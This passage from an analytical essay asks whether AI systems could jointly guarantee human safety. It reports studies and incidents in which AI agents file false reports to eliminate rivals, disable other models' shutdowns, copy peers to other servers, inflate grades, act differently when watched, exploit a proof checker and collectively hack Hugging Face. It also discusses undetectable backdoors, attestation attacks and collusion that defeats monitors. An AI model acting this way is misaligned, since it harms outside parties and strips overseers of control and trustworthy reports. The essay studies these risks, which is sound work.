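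Binding commitments would be as useful to the robbers as to the guarantors. Without them, each robber might fear that the others would keep more than their share, warn the humans in return for a reward, or rob it next. Hanson and Assadi relied on the last of these fears to protect human property, but proof that none of the six would ever rob another would remove it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that AI systems might work hard to become able to prove such things, because guaranteed promises would make so many other deals possible.

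The hostile pact may even be easier to form than the protective one. When success is worth 1.4, the protective pact fails if any one of the five guarantors refuses to join. But if one system refused to rob humans, the other five could still do it, and each would get 2.4 instead of 2. At least a few other systems would also have to refuse to stop them.

These numbers are invented, and human property might be worth much less to AI systems than peaceful trade with its owners. But the method of binding works whatever the agreement is for, so a chip that can confirm that a system is running a program to defend humans can also confirm that it is running one to rob them.

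### Identifying the running model

The programs in these theorems are short, and the players read exactly the code that will run. A modern AI system is a neural network with billions or trillions of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Before relying on another system's promise, an AI system would have to know that the network it had inspected was the one in use.

The usual method is remote attestation. A chip with a secret key computes a short fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the result. Another party can then check whether the fingerprint matches that of the model it inspected. Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips already offer versions of this, mainly so that customers can trust computers they rent.

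In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from parts that cost less than $1,000, placed it between a processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Some of these keys were used to sign attestation reports, and the researchers showed that an attacker could use them to get around Nvidia's protections as well. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which keeps out most criminals. But a member of the pact might own the machines whose reports the others relied on, and would then have that access.

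Better hardware may prevent this attack, but even a genuine fingerprint would leave important gaps. The same weights can behave very differently with other instructions, memories or tools. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that agents may be unable to inspect code fully, and that someone may modify it afterwards. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) suggests that players might need assurance about one another's inputs, or a way to check one another's state until the moment they act.

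Attestation also cannot show that a system has no other copies. A member could run a faithful copy on the chips that others inspect and a different version elsewhere. The pact would need a list of every large data centre and a way to find hidden ones.

### Predicting what a network will do

Knowing which network is running is useful only if the other members can tell what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random text, so its accuracy did not depend only on recognising famous strategies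 by name.

This is a good result for a model released in April 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But each of the five guarantors in the lottery has to judge four others. If it judged each correctly 88% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right about all four only 60% of the time. The models also made more mistakes about programs that used randomness. The programs tested were short Python programs, which are far easier to read than a neural network.

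Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play repeated games, showing each model the code its opponent had used in the previous round. They told some models to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive models sometimes wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

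In a simulation of how these types would spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, depending on how common each was at the start. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the type that simply maximised its score always won. So readable code did not reliably favour honest players, though the experiments covered only two games with two players each.

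Researchers have made some progress in finding hidden aims inside networks. In March 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that could study its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask it questions, failed. Members of a pact would therefore learn much more about one another by inspecting each other's networks than by asking questions. But the auditors knew that the model had a hidden aim, and the model was not smarter than they were.

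Outside tests are also limited in what they can find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how someone who trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger in it. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no practical test of the classifier's inputs and outputs could detect the trigger. An AI system might pass every test of its willingness to defend humans, yet still stand aside when it received a secret signal.

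Duclaux and colleagues prove that whenever players can change what their programs do without changing what the others see, the only stable outcomes in definite choices are those of the original game. In the illustration at 1.4, nobody would act. They give the example of a program that behaves well on test cases and differently elsewhere. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from real situations. Some AI models can often detect when they are being tested.

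Members may not need perfect knowledge, though. In the same paper, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each of their eight programs could learn about its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. In one series, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they faced a suitable partner. When the information removed 47% of a program's uncertainty about which opponent it faced, only mutual defection was stable. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed much less information, but those that required certainty needed complete information.

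These percentages describe eight toy programs and would not carry over to real AI systems. If the sudden jump did carry over, a pact could work well for years and then collapse after a small change, such as an upgrade that made one member's network slightly harder to read.

### Updates, successors and deposits

Companies often update their AI models, and even a small change gives the model a new fingerprint. A pact that trusted only exact copies would lapse with every update. Members could instead promise to have each new version pass the same inspection before it controlled anything important. This would delay useful upgrades, and a system that skipped the inspection might gain an advantage.

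A system could also evade its promise without technically breaking it, by building a successor that isn't bound by the promise and giving it all its money and computers. The original would still be willing to defend humans but no longer able to. The commitment would have to cover resources as well as the system, so that transferring a data centre also transferred the duty attached to it.

Deposits would avoid some of these difficulties. Each guarantor could place money or computing power under the control of a short program that everyone could read. If the lottery chose a guarantor and that guarantor did nothing, the program would automatically take its deposit. This would have the same effect as a fine, but no member would have to confront a shirker.

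The others would then need to understand only the short program, not every member's neural network. But somebody would have to run the computers that held the deposits, and the program would have to check whether a guarantor had really helped. A member might do something visible but useless, as the governments that banned aluminium sales to Italy did, and then ask for its deposit back.

### A sound trigger

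An automatic promise still needs a way to determine when a breach has occurred. In 1921 the League left that decision to each member, which let members do nothing. Software could remove that discretion, but the result would then depend heavily on who supplied the evidence. If the League's response had been automatic and had relied on the first Japanese reports from Mukden, which falsely blamed Chinese troops for an explosion, its members would have gone to war against China.

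An attacker might therefore find it easier to deceive the monitors than to defeat the guarantors. It could hide its own attack, or it could fake an attack by a rival so that the other members would destroy the rival. An honest guarantor that noticed the fraud would still have to help, since no member could refuse. If the pact let members refuse when they had strong evidence of fraud, they could falsely claim to have it to avoid the burden of enforcement.

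False alarms would be a danger even if nobody cheated. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 1,000, and a monitor always detects it but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and an automatic response to any of those ten will hit an innocent system. If the pact requires two independent monitors with the same error rate to agree, about ten of every eleven alarms will be real. But monitors built from similar AI models may make the same mistakes, in which case a second one adds little.

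Members could also automate only the enforcement steps they can reverse. An alarm might freeze the suspect's payments and block it from renting computing power for a day, while force would require a further decision. This would reduce the risk of a chain reaction like the one in 1914. But the lottery would no longer guarantee that anyone would fight, and a fast attacker might finish its attack within the day.

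### How humans could check the pact

People relying on such a pact would need to know that it protected them. They might be able to read a short program that held deposits, but probably not the networks inside systems much more capable than themselves. A pact could contain a public clause about defending humans and a hidden agreement about when to ignore it. Members could find the hidden agreement by inspecting one another, but humans would see only the public clause.

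A protective pact needs its members to learn a great deal about one another, but making AI systems easier for one another to read could also weaken other safeguards. Some plans for controlling AI have one model check another's work and report anything suspicious. Duclaux and colleagues point out that these plans fail if the models cooperate against their users. In their experiments, more information about the opponent generally led to more cooperation, which they treat as a model of collusion. They conclude that developers should pay attention to how much AI agents can learn about one another.

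Humans might avoid some of this conflict by acting as go-betweens. A human-run institute could inspect each network and certify only that it would carry out its duty in the lottery. The AI systems would see the certificates but not one another's weights. This would give them less information to use in a secret agreement and a reason to keep the institute independent. The arrangement could work only while the inspectors understood the networks well enough to find a hidden exception and the systems had no better way to inspect one another.

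People would also have to decide whether they could switch the pact off. An off switch would let them stop a mistaken war or correct a badly written rule, but an attacker might trick or threaten them into using it, and the other members could never be sure that the promise would hold. People could instead keep the right to halt the use of force but not the freezing of an attacker's payments and computing power. That would protect them from some of the worst mistakes, but an attacker with enough money and computers of its own would need only to persuade or frighten whoever held the switch.

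## How AI agents behave when they could restrain one another

Inspecting a system's network may help its partners predict what it will do. Researchers can also watch how AI agents, meaning models that take actions as well as write text, treat one another. In 2025 and 2026, several teams studied agents that could report, punish or protect other agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company together without being asked, and outside researchers later studied their messages and reasoning.

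### Accusing a competitor

Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated settings in which agents compete in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and simulated users vote for the posts they like. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users choose the better answer. In the third, fishing businesses share a lake whose fish stock recovers only if they don't catch too much. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and any agent could report another for breaking them. At first, the system removed an agent as soon as one other agent reported it, and the removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

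Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning they tended to act against their developers' intentions. Ye and Steinhardt made them this way by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. They trained the other half on good advice and secure code.

The misaligned agents broke the rules more often, for example by inventing claims about their products. They also used the reporting system against their competitors. In the advertising and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was false, and the system removed innocent agents almost as fast as guilty ones. Only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. A few threatened rivals or tried to recruit others to file reports.

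In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt think this was because the agents had different interests there. An advertiser can win votes when any competitor disappears, honest or not. A fishing business gains more from removing whoever is emptying the lake, because overfishing leaves less for everyone.

But that honesty was fragile. In another version, Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents by telling them to win at all costs, without mentioning false reports. In the fishery, these agents accused others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

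If an attack on humans also damaged an AI system's own interests, the system would be like a fishing business in a pact. If the attack did it no harm, it would be more like an advertiser, and might accuse a competitor of hurting humans whether or not this was true. Paying AI informers, as David Brin proposed, would increase the temptation to make false accusations.

### Keeping a record of each accuser

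Ye and Steinhardt next had a very small language model check each report before the system removed anyone. This helped, but an agent whose report failed the check lost nothing and could try again in the next round. They then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. That deterred lying, but it also punished honest mistakes, and the checker itself made mistakes.

Their better solution gave each agent a reliability score of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* is the number of its reports that were confirmed and *f* is the number that were rejected. A new agent starts at two-thirds. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to the suspicion against the accused, and runs a check only once that suspicion reaches two-thirds. A new agent can trigger a check alone, while an agent with a bad record needs support from others or has to keep reporting.

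An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, its score would be 12/23, or about 0.52. The final version therefore counts each false report more heavily than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, ten false reports count as 165. The agent's score then falls to 12/178, or about 0.07, and it would take ten of its reports to trigger a check.

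The table shows how well each method distinguished rule-breakers from innocent agents when training had made half the agents misaligned. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Response to a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the accuser if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
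| Weigh reports by the accuser's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Do the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The last method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best method caught the same share of guilty agents as the original rule and removed innocent ones at half the rate.

A pact could use similar scores to make false alarms less dangerous. But the agents in these simulations could file a report without giving anything up, and the system then handled enforcement. No agent had to risk anything to stop another, and none was strong enough to resist removal. The results are therefore useful evidence about whether AI systems would report truthfully, but provide little evidence about whether they would be willing to act as guarantors. Ye and Steinhardt also warn that a sophisticated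 agent might deceive the model that checks the reports, a possibility they did not test.

### When punishment has a price

David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came closer to the guarantor's problem in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which had language models play a public goods game. Each player could keep its money or pay into a common pool that grew and was then shared equally, which gave each an incentive to free-ride. Players could also spend some of their money to reward contributors or punish those who did not contribute.

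Some conventional models kept cooperation high throughout the game. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much worse. OpenAI's o1 models, for example, often became free-riders, possibly because a model that calculates its own payoff carefully is more likely to work out that it can leave the paying to others. The guarantors in the six-system illustration hold back because of a similar calculation.

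This result is worrying for a pact, because its members would presumably be good at reasoning. But the models are now old, and the game used small sums of imaginary money. Later agents that also reasoned at length behaved quite differently when they shared a goal, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Objectors with nobody to hear them

A Google DeepMind team led by Davide Paglieri saw agents object to one another's cheating without being prompted. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the team gave 71 math problems to 100 copies of its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The agents could talk to one another and share solutions, but were instructed not to cheat. After they had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. In the next 27 minutes, the group got the other 34 past the checker, mostly by exploiting the flaw.

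Nine agents cheated readily, and another five joined them after hesitating. Twenty-four, nearly two-thirds of the 38 that knew about the cheating, refused to take part and protested. They warned others, filed complaints and proposed repairs, and one stopped work until the organisers restored fair rules. According to tbreak, no human had alerted them to the cheating. The remaining 62 agents never noticed it.

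None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and nobody was watching the channel for complaints. The five honest agents that started cheating had seen cheats take credit for problems they were still working on. Without enforcement, members of a pact could also stop keeping their promises if they lost out to others that ignored theirs.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that this was a case study of how agents collaborate, and the team had not set out to test whether they would cheat. The percentages might be very different in another run. Like the agents in the fishery, the objectors were also reporting conduct that harmed them, because they could no longer earn credit for a problem once a cheat had claimed it.

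*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models report wrongdoing by people. The researchers gave agents ordinary office tasks in which the agents came across staged misconduct. Some families of models told outsiders, such as regulators, far more often than others did. Agents reported misconduct much more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task. An AI system busy with its own work might therefore ignore an attack on humans that it would have reported if asked to watch for one.

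### Protecting a colleague

An AI system may also avoid acting against another that it has worked with. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested eight models from American and Chinese companies. Each model had a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or moving files off a server that was about to close. If it did the job properly, the company would shut down or delete the other model. The model had access to information about how well the two had worked together, but nobody told it to protect the other model.

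All eight models protected another model in some trials, by giving it better marks than it deserved, disabling its shutdown or copying it to another server. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives some of the highest rates. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model to another server in up to 97%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, arguing that shutting down the other model was unethical or that the model deserved an appeal.

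The models also protected uncooperative colleagues, though less often. Having a colleague present made them more protective of themselves too. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when there was none.

Some critics suspect that the experiment produced these results because the models may have recognised that the company was imaginary. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports this objection and quotes Potter's reply: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." This is a reasonable answer to people who read loyalty into the results, but it does not settle how the models would behave in a real company. Potter's team found that a newer Gemini model often copied its colleague when it ran in software that companies use for real agents, although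 the scenario was still artificial.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated parts of the study with five of the models. It found the same general pattern, with models giving more protection to colleagues that had been cooperative. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore much less certain than the general finding.

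The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is good evidence that these models have no special loyalty to other AIs. They may protect colleagues because they learned from human writing that people are reluctant to get a colleague fired, or because their safety training taught them too broad an idea of harm.

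France protected Italy in 1935 because it needed Italy's help against Germany. The models in these experiments had nothing obvious to gain from their colleague's survival, yet many still protected it. Members of a pact might likewise hesitate to disable a system they had worked with for years, even if it was no longer useful to them. However, the colleague had only done poor work or was on the wrong server, so a model that would save it from deletion might still act against one that was killing people.

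The similar treatment of humans is encouraging for people who work closely with AI systems. A pact must also protect people no guarantor has met, and the result is less encouraging for them because the models gave the most protection to colleagues they had reason to trust.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened next. The three researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought.

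OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to trick the program that would score them. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

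Many of the agents knew that the attack was not part of their task. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, while another continued the attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

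The agents sometimes restrained one another. They had developed a custom of announcing plans so that others could veto them. When one agent asked whether it should email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. So the agents could respond to a peer's ethical objection, but almost none raised one against the attack as a whole. The custom mainly kept them from getting in one another's way. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

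Wijk and colleagues searched all the records for agents that had thought about alerting humans to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, though some press accounts say six, and none did alert humans. One agent thought that reporting was not its job, and others saw no easy way to report but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where most of the other agents were taking part in the attack.

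The agents were far more willing to make sacrifices for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test but might teach the others something useful. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and agents often shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks.

These sacrifices look less impressive given that many volunteers were near the end of their allotted time or believed they had already failed. One that still had plenty of time concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned its experiment because the experiment might have spoiled a solution it expected to pass. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scoring, while only 21 mentioned helping or strengthening the group. An AI model made that count and the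 investigators did not have time to check it, but it suggests that most agents expected some benefit for themselves.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. They had similar tasks and were trying to get the same thing from the scoring program. One OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. The incident shows that copies with a common goal can act together on a large scale, but it did not test whether rival systems would do so, and none of the agents had promised to protect Hugging Face.

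The investigation also had limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search it. They could not rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI also removed some details, but the investigators say that, except where noted, none were important to their conclusions.

The July test was not the only case of such unauthorised cooperation. Clark reports that in June agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mostly to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that copies of a model may go wrong together, and that agents which are safe individually can be unsafe as a group. If several members of a pact ran copies of one model, they might act together easily but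 also be likely to make the same mistake.

DeepMind's agents were also all copies of one model, yet many of them objected to cheating. The two groups ran on different models, which may explain much of the contrast. But their incentives also differed. DeepMind's agents were competing for credit, so the cheating harmed them directly. OpenAI's agents hoped to benefit from the attack, and the harm fell on Hugging Face, a company outside the group. Humans who relied on AI guarantors could be in the same position as Hugging Face, because none of the guarantors might lose anything when other AIs attacked humans.

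### What developers tell their models to do

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to help other AIs, including its own copies, with rogue behaviour. Claude should also report such behaviour to the people or organisations it works for, even if they have not asked. If Claude had been on the OpenAI agents' message board, it should therefore have reported the other agents' behaviour. Anthropic is more cautious about human wrongdoing, and for now largely rules out Claude reporting it to outsiders without permission, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough.

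The same document might also make Claude more protective of other models. It says Anthropic will try to preserve the models it retires, and Kahn suggests Claude could infer from this that deleting a model is bad. He adds that the document doesn't explicitly tell Claude to save other AIs.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, said in its 2025 versions that a model should pursue only the goals its instructions give it. It should not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model could still tell its own user about another agent's misconduct, which is different from contacting the police or attacking the other agent. One agent explained that it had not reported the hacking because "that's not my task", which sounds like a careless reading of this rule.

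Under either company's rules, a model should at most inform the people in charge, who then decide what to do. A pact would need AI guarantors to disable an attacker themselves, perhaps when no human could give the order, and a model that followed the current rules would refuse. The companies have good reason to be cautious, because a model prepared to attack other systems whenever it judged this right could do great damage by mistake.

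As long as people can still switch off a misbehaving system, it may be enough for other agents to report it to them. Developers could make reporting easier by giving every agent a simple way to reach a person who will read its report. OpenAI's agents did not see such a route, and DeepMind's objectors had one that nobody was watching. Agents that make false accusations, like those Ye and Steinhardt describe, would also use it, so whoever received the reports would have to keep track of which agents had lied before.

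## Do populations of AI systems meet the conditions for collective security?

Developers tell today's models to report misconduct and leave the response to people, so only states have a long record as guarantors facing an attacker. In this table, "stake" means what the guarantors stood to lose if the attack succeeded.

| Protected party | Was the violation clear? | Guarantors' stake | Who bore the burden | Speed | Outcome |
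|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1832 | Yes | Strong for Britain and France | Britain and France | About a year after the powers set terms | Saved |
| Belgium, 1914 | Yes | Strong for Britain | Britain and its allies | Same day | Restored after four years |
| Luxembourg, 1914 | Yes | Weak | No guarantor acted for it | No response | Occupied for four years |
| Bulgaria, 1925 | Partly | Weak | Greece, which paid compensation | Days | Saved |
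| Manchuria, 1931 | Disputed for a year | Weak | China | Finding after 17 months | Lost |
| Abyssinia, 1935 | Yes | Weak, and France needed Italy | Italy's trading partners | Partial sanctions after six weeks | Lost |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Yes | Strong, but less immediate | Czechoslovakia | No response | Lost |
| South Korea, 1950 | Yes | Strong for the United States | Mostly South Korea and the United States | Days | Saved after three years of war |
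| Kuwait, 1990 | Yes | Strong | American troops, Gulf and Japanese money | Embargo in four days, war in five months | Restored after seven months |
| Benghazi, 2011 | Partly, since outsiders feared a massacre | Weak, but with little risk | A few NATO members | Two days after the vote | City saved, country unstable |
| Syrian civilians, from 2011 | Yes | Weak, and Russia backed the government | Syrians | No joint action | Not protected |
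| El Fasher, 2025 | Yes | Weak | Its inhabitants | No rescue | Lost |

Uncertainty about the facts explains few of the failures. Everyone could see who had attacked Abyssinia and Luxembourg, and who was besieging El Fasher.

The guarantors' stake explains more. Guarantors fought for Belgium, South Korea and Kuwait, where they had a strong interest. They had less at stake in Bulgaria and Benghazi but helped anyway, because Greece and Libya could do them little harm. The main exception is Czechoslovakia. France had a strong interest in its survival but did not fight for it, because France thought it could safely put off fighting Germany.

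A slow rescue can still restore a state, as it did in Kuwait and Belgium, but it comes too late for people who die in the meantime. Members of a pact to protect human lives would have to act much sooner.

Twelve cases can't prove much, especially since most are famous failures. Attacks that a promise deterred left no crisis to study. Knowing that a guarantor fought also makes it easy to call its interest strong, which makes the pattern look neater than it is. The cases also influenced one another, as Mussolini had seen Japan keep Manchuria before he invaded Abyssinia. Research on a much larger set of international disputes supports one part of the pattern. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that members may leave the effort to their partners or compete with them, so the sum of their individual strengths is a poor measure of what they can do together. The number of guarantors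 that have signed a pact is therefore weak evidence of how hard they will fight.

### Clear violations and impartial judges

AI systems should be better than states at recognising a sudden attack by a single system, because computers can keep detailed records and guarantors can read them in seconds. They may be worse at recognising harm that many systems cause together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense, without communicating or agreeing to collude.

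An offender could also change its identity, which Italy could not do in 1935. Idowu et al. point out that a developer might respond to a penalty on one model by changing 1% of it and releasing the result under a new name. There is no accepted rule for when a modified model becomes a different one. A pact could avoid some of this trouble by penalising whoever owns the computers.

Impartiality looks no easier for AI systems than for states. Although AI systems have no old wars to resent, their owners have business partners to protect. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and also rent it computing power, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. If Anthropic or OpenAI were the violator, its investors' systems would be in much the same position as France in 1935, which was reluctant to punish Italy for invading Ethiopia because it wanted Italy's support against Germany.

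In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Together with the experiments in which models protected other models, this suggests that the systems most similar to a violator might judge it most leniently.

### Few developers and many copies

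Collective security requires power to be dispersed enough that the other members can defeat any attacker. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the most capable AI models. By one measure, these models were becoming more evenly matched in early 2025. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the gap in score between the top-ranked and tenth-ranked models had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

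But a pleasant chatbot is not necessarily a strong guarantor, and public rankings leave out models that companies use only internally, such as the one that powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Computing power is also much less evenly spread than chatbot scores. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China had 15%. Companies owned 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, but the earlier illustration's assumption of six equal systems still looks optimistic.

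The balance of power can also change faster among AI systems than among states, because a developer may overtake its rivals with a single new model. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* reports that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. Its model shows how shifts in relative power can undermine a settlement among the winners, although a dangerous defeated enemy can hold them together. AI systems probably do worse than states on this condition, because few of them are strong and the balance among those few may not last.

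Even if the systems were equally strong, they might not be independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, and sometimes on one another's output. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies. A pact would consist of the most capable systems, so its members may be especially likely to share mistakes.

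Models also make similar choices on open-ended requests, where no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. This result makes it unsafe to assume that systems with different names will fail independently, though it doesn't show that they would betray humans together.

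Such dependence can greatly weaken a pact. In the six-system illustration, stopping an attacker takes three of the other five systems. If each is 90% reliable and they fail independently, at least three will be available 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the six systems run on three models, two systems to each. If one system attacks because of a fault in its model, the other system on that model may fail too. In that case, three systems will be available only if both remaining models work. If each model has a 90% chance of working, the chance of stopping the attack falls to 81%.

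It could be worse if the twin joined the attack. At the same ratio of three guarantors to one attacker, stopping both would take six systems, and only four would be left. Mearsheimer thought a collective security system among states could probably handle at most two aggressive great powers at once, and even then with difficulty. Inis Claude likewise wrote that the theory "assumes the lonely aggressor". An AI attacker with thousands of copies would count as one aggressor if its copies obeyed a single plan, but several members running the same faulty model would be harder to outnumber.

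Near-universal membership may be easier to achieve among the strongest AI systems than among states. If a few companies control most of the advanced systems, an agreement among those companies would cover most of the power. Models that anyone can download are the exception, because nobody can sign for every copy. A downloaded model on a few rented machines could not defeat the guarantors, but many such copies could keep a violator supplied, as non-members of the League did for Italy. The pact would also need a rule for who gets a vote. If every system had a vote, an owner could gain votes by making copies.

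### A common stake and the will to pay

The condition AI systems meet least well is that members see an attack anywhere as a threat to them all. They may share a strong interest in reliable electricity, secure data centres and protection from one another. None of these interests requires them to protect humans, unless an attack on humans also damages something the systems need.

AI systems could share an interest in exploiting humans. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier when the members of a small group deal with each other repeatedly, can observe one another and can credibly punish cheats. It also helps if newcomers struggle to enter the market. Much the same conditions would make a pact to protect humans easier to run.

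They give the example of French mobile telephony, where three companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands to keep their customers. A new AI system might break up a conspiracy against humans in the same way, but it could also free-ride on the systems that had agreed to protect humans, and so disrupt their pact.

It is not yet known whether AI systems would be willing to make the sacrifices that collective security requires. Developers can train a system to value human safety, but nobody can shape a state's motives in this way. If the training worked and lasted, it would remove the cause of free-riding. But in *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) use a mathematical model of a great power and its partners to show that when the great power gains more from fighting, attackers are more likely to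 be deterred, but its partners free-ride more. Similarly, if one developer built a system especially devoted to protecting humans, other systems might do less because they expected it to act.

For now, each system's owner would also have to be willing to let it take part. A company that feared lawsuits, retaliation or the loss of a large customer could order its system to stay out, and a government could order the company to keep it out. The other members could therefore be wrong about what a system would do even after inspecting it thoroughly, as the League's sanctions committee was wrong about Canada, which disowned its own delegate's proposal on oil. Competition law could be another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to refuse service to another company may be illegal even when its purpose is to protect people.

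Taking control away from the owners would have the same drawback as giving the pact no off switch. As long as owners keep control, a pact among AI systems is largely a pact among companies, so it should bind the companies directly, with duties and penalties that a court can enforce.

### Fast messages and slow decisions

AI systems can share evidence and count votes much faster than the League's Council could. But if each system has to wait for its owner's lawyers to approve a response, the pact may take days to decide while an attack takes minutes. The systems therefore have a speed advantage over states only for measures that their owners have approved in advance.

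Speed also makes mistakes harder to stop. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn that an error in a decentralised electricity grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout. They add that good behaviour by each part of a system does not always produce good results overall. For example, five guarantors might each sensibly cut a suspect off from power and together bring down a grid that a hospital depends on. AI systems can meet the condition of a quick procedure more easily than states can, but it is unknown whether their quick decisions would be right.

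### Trust among members, with humans outside

Mearsheimer's main objection is that collective security depends on trust but doesn't explain where that trust comes from. Members must believe that nearly all the others have sincerely given up aggression and will defend any member that is attacked. But the arrangement exists because some state may attack, and no member can be sure which one, so each has good reason to fear the rest and keep looking after itself.

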